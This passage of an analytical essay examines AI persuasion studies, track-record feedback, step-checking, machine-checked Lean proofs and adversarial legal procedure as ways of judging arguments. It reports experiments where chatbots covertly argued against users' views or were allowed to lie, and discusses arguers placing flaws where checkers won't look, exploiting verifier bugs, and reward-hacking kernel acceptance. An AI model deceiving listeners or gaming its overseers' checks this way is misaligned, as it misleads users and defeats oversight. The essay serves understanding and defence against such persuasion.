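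If a judge can't tell which claims are wrong, it makes little difference to her whether errors cause persuasion or merely accompany it. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert persuaders across 18,978 conversations. The average number of claims in each experimental condition explained 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness between conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75 percent. Listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was barely correlated (0.05) with the proportion of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot.

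The same study helps explain why AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 percentage points before they had practised against it. Unconstrained, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and was 4.2 points less persuasive. Listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. After practising against the AI, debaters made about 50% more claims but were not significantly more persuasive.

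Liu and colleagues had instead suggested that Claude persuaded people partly by using words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". The later study did not support this, because AI used fewer such words than its human rivals and was still more persuasive. The number of claims is the better-supported explanation, but nobody has established why making more claims persuades people. A longer conversation may contain a point that suits the listener, or people may take the number of reasons as a sign that the case is strong.

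A long list of facts, like polished prose, is weaker evidence now that a model can produce one for either side. The political experiments can't measure how much weaker, because their questions had no known correct answers to score against. They show only that listeners responded to the number of claims, largely regardless of their accuracy.

### Why people argue back less with an AI

The listener's behaviour also affects how persuasive an argument is. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model tried to change every participant's mind, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who believed their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

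The AI's advantage seems to arise because people consider its position fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it. Arguing back leads people to think of reasons for their own view, which makes them harder to persuade. Tomaino reports that when participants learned that the AI could be persuaded, they argued more and its advantage shrank. The same happened when they had an explicit goal of persuading their partner. The advantage also shrank when they received a message they could not answer.

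Believing that a partner is an AI may not have this effect everywhere. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it described itself as a human or an AI. People may have firmer opinions about immigration than about exercise, and perhaps they defend those opinions whether a human or an AI challenges them.

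A listener who argues back less doesn't necessarily judge less well. If objections weaken true and false cases equally, raising none only makes the arguer more persuasive overall, and she can correct for that. But if objections weaken false cases more, a listener who raises none also loses some of the extra persuasiveness of true claims, which she can't recover. Tomaino's questions had no right answers, so they can't distinguish these possibilities. The second seems likely when the listener knows something about the subject, because an objection forces the arguer to address a point it might otherwise have left out. When she knows little, her objections may only protect what she already believed.

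### From an average to one reader

None of these figures is the likelihood ratio a particular reader should use. Suppose that arguments for true claims convince Ana 80 percent of the time and arguments for false ones 20 percent, a ratio of 4. Either kind convinces Ben 90 percent of the time, a ratio of 1. In an experiment with equal numbers of people like Ana and people like Ben, arguments for true claims would convince 85 percent of people and arguments for false ones 55 percent, a ratio of about 1.5. If Ana and Ben start at even odds and apply that ratio when an argument convinces them, both will end at about 61 percent, when Ana should be at 80 percent and Ben still at 50.

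Participants in the experiments differed in how easily they were persuaded. Costello and colleagues estimated the gap between how strongly a person would believe a theory after hearing the case for it and after hearing the case against it. The gap averaged 17.5 points for the quarter of participants who were hardest to persuade and 39.1 points for the quarter who were easiest. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. More educated people were slightly harder to persuade. Political views, religion and age had no reliable association with the size of the gap.

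The estimate doesn't show that a frequent user can trust her own reactions, because it adds movement towards the truth to movement away from it. It measures how easily an AI can move someone, not how well that person tells true claims from false ones. Someone who ignores every argument will barely move, but she also learns nothing from her reactions.

The results also differ by topic. The total distance was 38.7 points for the theory that the September 11 attacks were an inside job and 18.3 for the theory of a cover-up at Area 51. In the quiz, human persuaders had a ratio of 2.4 over all the questions but 3.2 on trivia and illusions alone. A reader's own ratio probably varies at least as much, since she may spot an error in an argument about her profession but miss the same error in an argument about ancient history.

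The experiments also fixed how often the arguer was on the true side, which in the quiz was half the time. A salesperson's chatbot may be on the false side much more often than that, and a model answering an ordinary factual question much less often. A reader who takes the likelihood ratio from an experiment therefore still has to estimate the prior odds for her own situation. The ratio may also have changed, because most of the models in these studies are at least a generation old, and newer ones may be better at defending falsehoods or more likely to refuse.

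### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation about the subject, usually for money. In ordinary life, a message has to reach someone before it can persuade them. Chen and colleagues found that once people were paying attention, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. They estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but judged that campaigns could expand the traditional methods much more easily. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them.

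Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for everyday tasks for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

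Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on the question, these shifts would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The main obstacle to covert persuasion was that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert version had had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested topics for everyone, but 40 percent still never encountered the subject.

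Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. If the covert version had no effect on people who never encountered the subject, its average effect on the rest was about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot had instructions to mention basic income only in passing, at most once in a relevant session, so even the people it reached heard much less argument than those in the open conversation. In an earlier test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar covert instructions, and attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, so the instructions could evidently persuade people who stayed on the subject.

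Laboratory effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the expert comparison five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. People may drift back towards their earlier opinions, which would remove true beliefs along with false ones. Researchers couldn't check this in either follow-up, because the questions were political.

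Small effects in the field are reassuring about covert political influence, but they don't make a convincing argument better evidence. They are also little reassurance for someone who asks a model for its best case, since she chose the subject and is already paying attention. Her situation is much closer to the open conversation that moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. An overseer is in a similar position, because her job is to read a model's explanations of its own work.

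## Checking the source's record and the argument's steps

In most of these experiments, listeners had little to judge by except the argument. A judge can do better if she has an independent way to find out what is true. She can compare the source's earlier answers with the facts to learn how often it is right, or she can test the steps of the current argument, which doesn't require her to trust the source.

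### Learning how often a source is right

A simple way for a judge to estimate a source's accuracy is to count its hits and misses, adding a few imaginary ones to represent what she believed beforehand. If she adds one of each, a source that has been right four times out of four has an estimated accuracy of 5/6, or 83 percent, and a source that has been wrong all four times has an estimated accuracy of 1/6, or 17 percent.

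If a question has two possible answers and a source is equally accurate whichever is right, the likelihood ratio of its answer is its accuracy divided by its error rate. That is 5 for the first source and 1/5 for the second, so the second is just as informative if the judge reverses its answers. A source that is right half the time has a ratio of 1 and gives her no information. A source that was always wrong would reveal the right answer every time, and it would have to be as good at identifying that answer as a source that was always right. On a question with five possible answers, a source that was always wrong would rule out only one of them.

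The imaginary counts matter a lot when the real record is short. Someone who has found AI systems reliable in the past might start with nine hits and one miss. After watching a new system fail four times, she would still put its accuracy at 9/14, or 64 percent, and could reasonably take its advice on a question where she had no view of her own.

She can keep a record only if she learns from an independent source whether the arguer was right (ground-truth feedback). Jones and colleagues tested how much people depend on this feedback in four experiments.

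### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice reasoning questions and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was which way a helium balloon moves when the car it is in accelerates (forwards). They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which was told to defend an assigned answer and was allowed to lie. In the fourth it was either GPT-5 or another participant.

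In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often people ended up choosing the adviser's answer in that conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
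|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: bare hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: bare hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

These figures are so high partly because the last question in Experiments 1 and 2 was one the participant felt unsure about. In Experiment 3, the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so everyone who followed the adviser gave up a right answer.

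Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback, because the researchers randomly chose which of the 420 students received it. With feedback, people followed the helpful model more often than the unhelpful one (67 percent versus 21 percent). Without it, they followed the unhelpful model more often (48 percent versus 38 percent), but this difference was not statistically significant. In Experiment 2, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right all four times.

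Even with feedback, people learned less than they could have. After the unhelpful model had missed four times, its disagreement should have made participants in Experiment 3 more confident in their own answers. Instead, their confidence moved an average of 24 points towards the model's answer, on a scale where 100 points separate certainty in one answer from certainty in the other. In Experiment 1, people followed the unhelpful model 61 percent of the time. A strong prior belief that AI is accurate could justify some of this, but these participants also rated the model's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so they seem to have noticed its record without fully acting on it.

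Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only a hint that named an answer as correct, without giving reasons. With feedback, they followed a helpful source more than an unhelpful one, as participants who conversed with the model did. Jones and colleagues found no clear evidence that conversation made the record matter more. A simpler explanation is that people learn whether a signal is reliable, and that arguments separately add to its influence. Arguments may also help a discredited source keep some of that influence. Over the first four questions, agreement with unhelpful hints that contradicted the participant fell from 29 to 4 percent, while agreement with the unhelpful model in conversation fell only from 61 to 42 percent.

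Human advisers gained almost nothing from a good record. One likely reason is that the researchers had assigned them their answers, and many could not explain why a right answer was right. When arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for GPT-5. One adviser claimed that Mount Everest isn't a mile tall. The listener then learned from feedback that the answer was right, after hearing a bad reason for it.

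Trust in the models also started high. In Experiment 4, people who disagreed with GPT-5 in their first conversation switched to its answer 83 percent of the time, before it had any record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly lose trust in these systems rather than gain it. But in Experiment 3, people followed the helpful model 67 percent of the time with feedback and 38 percent without, which suggests that confirmed successes matter too. The feedback had also shown these participants that they had been confidently wrong about two of the four earlier questions.

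### Learning without feedback

Earlier studies had found that people can sometimes judge advisers without feedback. In one that Jones and colleagues describe, participants guessed the dates of historical events, and an adviser who dated the US constitution to 1450 would have revealed ignorance. An adviser choosing between two answers has fewer ways to reveal ignorance, and a model can make an implausible answer sound reasonable by explaining it.

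People can also use their own knowledge in place of feedback, by trusting advisers who agree with them. This works only if they are usually right. If a judge is right about 90 percent of the questions she asks, an adviser that is also right 90 percent of the time will agree with her on 82 percent of them, while one that guesses will agree on half. If the judge is right only half the time, every adviser will agree with her on half, and she will learn nothing. Jones and colleagues deliberately created this second situation. Participants had been right about half of the first four questions, and the adviser agreed with them on half.

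A user can therefore learn something about a model by asking it questions in a field she knows well. She should not reveal her own answers first, because a model that flatters her will seem accurate. She also has to act on what she finds. In Experiments 2 and 3, participants who got no feedback rejected the adviser's false answers more often than its true ones in the early conversations, but they didn't become less willing to follow it in the last one. Perhaps they felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

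Outside a laboratory, feedback is often late or ambiguous. Someone who takes a model's career advice may wait years for the result, which will also depend on the economy and luck. An overseer can create her own feedback by giving a system tasks with known answers or paying for a thorough audit of a random sample of its work.

### Confidence and the truth advantage

Jones and colleagues also measured whether the models persuaded better when they were right. In the first conversations of Experiments 1 and 2, before the model had a record, people who disagreed with it switched to its answer 84 percent of the time when it was right and 57 percent of the time when it was wrong. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, enough to raise a probability from 50 percent to 60. The advantage disappeared in the final conversations, where people felt unsure. In Experiment 1, the model persuaded people in 76 percent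 of the final conversations where it argued for the truth and 82 percent where it argued for a falsehood, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The participant's initial confidence explains much of this. When Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record could not affect the comparison, their statistical model predicted that wrong answers would persuade 82 percent of people who had rated their confidence at 50 percent, and right answers 83 percent. At 90 percent confidence, the figures were 60 and 77 percent. Confidence made people much harder to talk out of a right answer but only slightly harder to talk out of a wrong one, probably because those who were right could more often see what was wrong with the adviser's argument.

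Conversation also seems necessary. Among people in Experiment 3 who got no feedback, bare hints were no more persuasive when true than when false (25 percent against 32). In the conversations, the gap was large over the first four questions (81 percent against 48) but small in the very first one (65 against 59), so the advantage isn't equally clear in every experiment.

But a judge can't rely on her confidence alone. The questions were deliberately tricky, and 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. Suppose a model convinces one of these people that the opposite answer is right. The odds that the model is right start at 45 to 55, and the ratio of 77 to 60 raises them to about even, so she should end up undecided.

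People who claimed expertise in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others, but people who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade. The human advisers in Experiment 4 succeeded 43 percent of the time when arguing for a false answer they had originally given themselves, but only 26 percent of the time when the false answer contradicted their original one. People evidently find it hard to defend something they think is false, which may have helped the advisers' listeners.

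### When a record stops applying

A record supports a prediction only if the process that produced it is still operating. Experiment 1 deliberately broke this condition. The researchers assigned the model's side again for the last conversation, so it was equally likely to be right or wrong regardless of its record. When a model with a perfect record argued for a false answer, it succeeded 96 percent of the time.

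The topic can change as well as the incentives. A model that has correctly answered a hundred questions about tax law may be unreliable on local planning rules. A company may also replace the model behind a familiar name, in which case the old record belongs partly to a different system.

A change of incentives is more dangerous, because the source may know the answer and still argue against it. Suppose a system is right 99 percent of the time when nobody interferes, which gives its answers a likelihood ratio of 99. If there is a 5 percent chance that someone has told it to defend this answer regardless of the facts, the ratio falls to about 17. Even a perfect record could not raise it above 20. A long record on unimportant questions is therefore weak evidence of reliability on a question where the model's operator has money at stake.

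It also matters why a source was wrong. A source that lacks knowledge of one subject may do well on another, but one instructed to mislead may give wrong answers even to questions it could answer correctly. Participants in Experiment 1 couldn't tell these two causes apart. They rated the unhelpful model as almost equally likely to have made honest errors (5.7 out of 7) and to have been instructed to argue for wrong answers (5.9).

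### Checking forty steps

The conversations contained better evidence than how convinced the participants felt. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the transcripts, and it found false statements in 94 percent of the conversations where an AI adviser defended a wrong answer and in 7 percent of those where it defended a right one. A listener who could spot every false statement, and found none, would have had evidence for the adviser's answer with a likelihood ratio of about 15. The participants couldn't do this, because they had no access to reference works and often didn't know the subject.

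Finding no flaw in part of an argument can be weak evidence that the whole argument is sound. Suppose an argument has 40 steps and is either entirely sound or has exactly one flawed step. A judge picks ten steps at random and checks them perfectly. All ten will pass if the argument is sound, but there is a 75 percent chance that they will also pass if it is flawed. Finding no flaw therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.75, or about 1.3, in favor of the argument being sound.

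| What the judge checks | Chance that a flawed argument passes | Likelihood ratio if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 random steps, perfectly | 75% | 1.3 |
| 20 random steps, perfectly | 50% | 2 |
| 38 random steps, perfectly | 5% | 20 |
| All 40 steps, with a 95% chance of catching the flaw | 5% | 20 |

Checking every step fairly well is as good as checking 38 of them perfectly. Spot checks are much better at catching careless work. If a flawed argument had eight bad steps, ten random checks would miss all of them only about 8 percent of the time, so a sound argument would be about 13 times as likely to pass. Spot checks are least useful against a skilled arguer who needs only one bad step to reach the wrong conclusion.

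The judge also has to choose steps that the arguer can't predict. If the arguer knows that she always reads the first ten, it can put the flaw in the eleventh, and she will learn nothing from her checks. A judge who catches 95 percent of ordinary errors might also catch only half of those in the most technical step. If the arguer puts the flaw there, the ratio falls from 20 to 2 even if she checks every step. Rereading the argument herself may not help, since she will probably miss the flaw again.

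A checker can also raise false alarms. If she wrongly objects to one sound step in a hundred, she will find fault with a third of all sound 40-step arguments. A pass still multiplies the odds by about 20, but an objection now lowers them only by a factor of about three, so she should recheck the objection before rejecting the argument.

One bad step in a long argument is a realistic problem. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal AI model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them for errors within 24 hours. The cause was a sign error, a plus in place of a minus or the reverse.

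These calculations assume the flaw is in one of the 40 steps, but an argument can also depend on an unstated false premise. Suppose a model argues that a search function always finds the right record. Each step correctly describes what the code does, but the conclusion follows only if the records are in alphabetical order, and they aren't. A judge who checks whether each sentence is true will pass them all.

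If one flawed argument in five goes wrong in an unstated premise, checking all 40 steps and catching 95 percent of the errors in them still lets through 24 percent of flawed arguments, and the ratio falls from 20 to about 4. Catching every error in the stated steps would raise it only to 5. To do better, the judge has to check whether each step follows from the earlier ones alone, which is harder than checking whether it is true. This also fails for some long arguments, because they contain an error that neither the judge nor an opponent can locate.

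### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. An author who relies on an unstated premise has to supply it or the check fails. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, so a company with a commercial interest in a theorem can't get a false one accepted unless the kernel has a bug.

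The polynomial Hirsch conjecture shows the value of such a check. It concerns polytopes, which extend flat-sided solids such as cubes and pyramids to higher dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges on the shortest route between the two corners that are farthest apart. The conjecture was that the diameter never exceeds some polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. In November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof by an internal model, and Faisal (2026) describes it in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*.

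The mathematician Gil Kalai led a collaborative online project on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010 that did not settle it. He welcomed the disproof in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts accepted the result without looking at the proof. She explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that experts had disagreed about the conjecture and most would not have bet either way, but that this disproof came with a Lean certificate. Someone who started at even odds could reasonably become almost certain without reading any of the proof's 57 pages.

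That would be reckless with an ordinary argument of the same length from the same source, but it is reasonable here because a false theorem would almost never pass. Looking at an example would also have been impractical, because the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to an AI's estimate that Huiberts relays.

The judge still has to check that the theorem answers her question. The disproof rules out a fast version of the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimization problems, if the method may move only from corner to corner along the edges. Huiberts points out that real software doesn't work this way. It uses tricks such as slightly changing the problem's limits, and versions that do this provably run in polynomial time. Someone who concluded from the theorem that this software must be slow would be wrong, even though the theorem is true.

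### What the checked statement says

A mismatch can also arise inside the formal code. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but the code also allows zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the false statement as well-formed, though it would reject any proof of it.

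A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version of it. In Lean's arithmetic for whole numbers, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives zero. Karazoupis used this to replace exact equality with a weaker condition, so that the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof of this version passed all six kernel checks.

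An arguer can also use definitions to disguise what a statement means. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can give the name of the Riemann hypothesis to a different statement, or redefine the whole numbers so that what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem is a different claim. For some theorems, checking the definitions takes a lot of work. The Xena Project describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups in which about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the statement means. The project had not yet found anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

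Sometimes the code proves less than a reader might assume. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, the Xena Project found around 38 whose code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean that a computer had checked the main theorem would have been wrong about 13 percent of the time.

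We also have to assume that the checker is correct. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a separate checker did not have this bug, but a proof could exploit different bugs in both checkers at once. Independent checkers protect well against accidents but less well against an arguer that searches for bugs. An AI system might do that during training if it were rewarded whenever the kernel accepted a proof.

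Suppose a kernel bug lets through a wrong answer to the judge's question once in 10,000 times, while a subtle mismatch between her question and the formal statement lets one through once in 50 times. The check has a likelihood ratio of about 50, and a better kernel would barely improve it. She would gain much more by having someone she trusts write the formal statement before the arguer begins. An overseer who asks for verified software faces the same problem. If she requires only that a program return a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

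The check also doesn't show that the accompanying explanation is right. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until it passes. They found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, did not match the written one. The theorem still holds if the formal statement is correct, but someone who reads the written proof to learn why it holds may learn something false.

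DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole approach. Almost fifty years ago, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing its proof. They now call OpenAI's October release industrial pollution, because it produces unread proofs faster than people can pay attention to them. This is a good argument that a certificate doesn't provide understanding, but a weaker one that it doesn't justify belief, since Huiberts had good reason to accept the Hirsch result before anyone had understood the proof. However, a kernel can't check that the statement means what people intended, so they still have to read it and agree that it does.

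### Policy, history and ethics

Most arguments people ask a language model for are very different from this. A model could give a machine-checked proof that a higher minimum wage reduces employment if employers behave as a simple economic model assumes. Economists disagree mainly about whether employers behave that way, and the proof would provide no evidence on that question.

Steps in these subjects are usually only probable, and small doubts add up. If a conclusion needs 40 independent steps and each is 98 percent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 45 percent. A judge could check every step, correctly find each one convincing, and still have little reason from that argument to accept the conclusion.

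A new fact can defeat a historical argument, but it can't make a valid proof invalid. Ten genuine letters may show that a minister wanted war, and an eleventh may show that he changed his mind. Checking the ten won't reveal the eleventh, so the selection of evidence matters in a way it doesn't for a proof. In ethics, people can also reasonably reject a premise because the conclusion seems wrong. If plausible premises lead to the conclusion that some cruelty is permissible, a reader may be more confident that the cruelty is wrong than that all the premises are right.

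The source's record is hard to use in these subjects too. Nobody can score a model's past answers about the justice of a war, and its success in mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers, is weak evidence of its judgment about war. Policy arguments sometimes include predictions that a judge can score. A model's claim that a wage increase won't reduce employment can include a figure and a date. But a recession in the meantime may make the result hard to interpret, and someone voting next month can't wait for it.

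## Opposed advocates in court

Courts decide many questions whose answers nobody can prove or check later. In common-law countries such as the United States, England and Ireland, they rely largely on hearing two lawyers, each of whom would have argued the opposite if hired by the other side. A lawyer's assertion that the client is right therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, as does a language model's assertion that its assigned side is right.

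Lawyers have nonetheless long believed that such hearings help to find the truth. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, discuss the Latin maxim *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"). Lawyers now treat it mainly as a rule of fairness, but it originally also expressed the idea that a judge who hears everyone is more likely to decide correctly. Economists have tried to work out when that is true, usually by comparing this adversarial procedure with an inquisitorial one, in which a neutral official investigates.

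### An opponent with a reason to answer

Suppose there are ten findings about the sleep supplement from the earlier example, four favourable and six unfavourable, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in its own direction. A naive judge, who takes the evidence she sees at face value, hears the four favourable findings and raises her probability that the supplement works from 50 percent to 84 percent. If an opponent then presents the other six, she drops to 31 percent, the same probability she would have reached from a complete and neutral report. She doesn't need to know how many findings there are or suspect anyone of hiding them.

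Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when competition can protect a judge like this, assuming she can verify what the parties tell her. A sophisticated judge who knows what facts could exist and what each party wants may not need competition, because she can draw the right conclusion from a single party's silence. For a judge without that knowledge, competition is generally not enough. But if the parties' interests are opposed enough, or if she is trying to advance the parties' own welfare, competition can reduce or eliminate her need for knowledge and suspicion.

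According to *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), full disclosure requires that at least one party want the truth known, whatever it is. Two companies arguing about whose supplement works better don't meet this condition, because if no such supplement works, neither company wants the customer to find out.

The opponent also needs enough time to answer. Suppose forty of a hundred findings are favourable and each side may present only five. The naive judge hears five for and five against and stays at 50 percent, although the full set would have made her almost certain that the supplement doesn't work. The opposing advocate removes the bias here, but the judge learns nothing unless one side's best five findings are visibly stronger than the other's.

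A paid opponent also has a reason to look for evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a 1999 analysis by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, in which a decision-maker can't observe how hard investigators work and can pay them only according to the final decision. Under these conditions, two advocates with opposed interests either produce more information than one neutral investigator or require less pay. A neutral investigator who earns a bonus for changing the decision has a reason to stop after finding one piece of evidence, since a second might cancel it. An opposing advocate earns a bonus by finding that second piece. This incentive matters less for language models, which will search for either side on request, though a user still can't easily tell how thorough each search was.

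### Rivals who both keep quiet

Competition can even reduce the information a judge receives. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20 percent chance of being highly effective for any given patient. Half of all patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy one only if it is more than 50 percent likely to be highly effective for them. Each company can either say nothing or run a test that tells every patient whether its drug would be highly effective for them.

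If neither company tests, each sells to 25 percent of patients, all from the half who always buy. If both test, each sells to 34 percent, because the sceptical patients now buy when a drug works for them. But if only one company tests, it sells to 20 percent and its rival sells to 40 percent, because patients who learn that the tested drug won't work well for them turn to the untested one. Each company does better by not testing, whatever the other does, so neither tests. If they colluded to maximize their joint sales, both would test.

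If each company can also test its rival's drug, each gains by revealing the other's failures, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove a general version of this. Competition never leaves the judge with less information than collusion would, whatever the parties want, if and only if each party can produce alone any more informative result that all of them could produce together.

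Disclosure duties bring a court closer to this condition. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and in criminal cases prosecutors have their duty under *Brady*. Suppose the opponent in the supplement example could discover only two of the six unfavourable findings without help. The naive judge would end at 69 percent. If the other side has to hand over everything it found, the opponent can present all six, and she ends at 31 percent.

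Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that producing information takes no money or effort, that the parties act at the same time, and that nobody can drown out another party's evidence with useless messages. If the parties take turns, each may withhold a helpful fact because it would provoke the other into revealing a damaging one. The third assumption is the hardest to accept for language models, which persuade people partly through the number of claims they make. Courts can limit the length of documents and speeches, but a user who asks two models to argue has to set the limits herself.

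### Questioning the witness

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". He also warned that a lawyer can use it to make the truth look like falsehood. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) uses a mathematical model to determine which effect is larger.

In their numerical example, the plaintiff is equally likely to be right or wrong. Half the time the only evidence is a clue that points the right way 70 percent of the time. The other half of the time there is also a second, decisive piece of evidence. Each party decides how hard to search, and can hide evidence but not forge it. A plaintiff who presents only a favourable clue may therefore be hiding decisive evidence for the defendant. Cross-examination is an imperfect test of whether the plaintiff has hidden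 something. In re-examination, the plaintiff's own lawyer asks further questions to repair the damage from cross-examination.

| Procedure | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds it | Honest plaintiff fails the questioning | Deceitful plaintiff fails it | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 86% | 50% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79% | 31% | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
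| Cross- and re-examination | 84% | 41% | 5% | 55% | 77.4% |

With cross-examination alone, the court makes more mistakes than with no questioning. The cross-examiner wants to win, so, like the prosecutor who designed his own investigation, he chooses questions that make as many plaintiffs as possible look evasive, stopping only where a failure would no longer persuade the judge. When a plaintiff fails cross-examination, the likelihood ratio in favour of the plaintiff having hidden something is only about 1.9. This leaves the judge exactly undecided about the case, so she finds for the defendant, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof. Some wrong verdicts for the plaintiff become wrong verdicts for the defendant, and the total number of errors would stay the same if both parties searched for evidence as hard as before. But they search less, because the plaintiff expects to win less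 often and the defendant can rely on questioning instead of evidence.

Re-examination lets most honest plaintiffs explain themselves. It also helps some deceitful ones, but the likelihood ratio of a failure rises to about 11. The cross-examiner knows that re-examination will follow and so has to choose questions that separate honest plaintiffs from deceitful ones.

Even so, the overall gain is less than one percentage point, and it depends on the kind of test available. In a second version of the example, where questioning more easily suggests that someone has hidden evidence than that they haven't, it makes courts less accurate. They decide correctly 76.8 percent of the time without any questioning, 71.7 percent with cross-examination alone, and 76.0 percent when re-examination is added. A judge who could see all the evidence would be right 85 percent of the time.

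### Penalties for lying

False claims are a greater danger than hidden facts if the judge can't check what the parties say. Suppose a witness always supports her side's story when it is true, and supports it half the time when it is false. Her testimony then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the threat of prosecution for perjury makes her support a false story only one time in ten, the ratio rises to 10.

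Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Costly Talk*, analyses two fully informed parties with conflicting interests who can both lie, but who face a larger penalty for bigger lies. The judge would learn nothing from them if there were no penalty, and everything if lying were impossible. Between these extremes, each party sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates. When they recommend different decisions, the judge knows that at least one report is false and that the truth is somewhere between the two, but she can't always work out where.

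In this model, penalizing one party's lies more heavily also makes the other party more truthful. That gives a court a reason to punish lying even when it can catch only one side. Vaccari contrasts these results with an earlier model by Winand Emons and Claude Fluet, in which the judge can choose any point on a scale, as when setting damages. Both parties in that model exaggerate by predictable amounts, so the judge can correct for it completely. Vaccari's judge has only two options and makes mistakes.

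### What silence means

The burden of proof determines who loses if neither side proves its case. It lets the judge consider a party's failure to produce a document, but it doesn't change the weight of any document.

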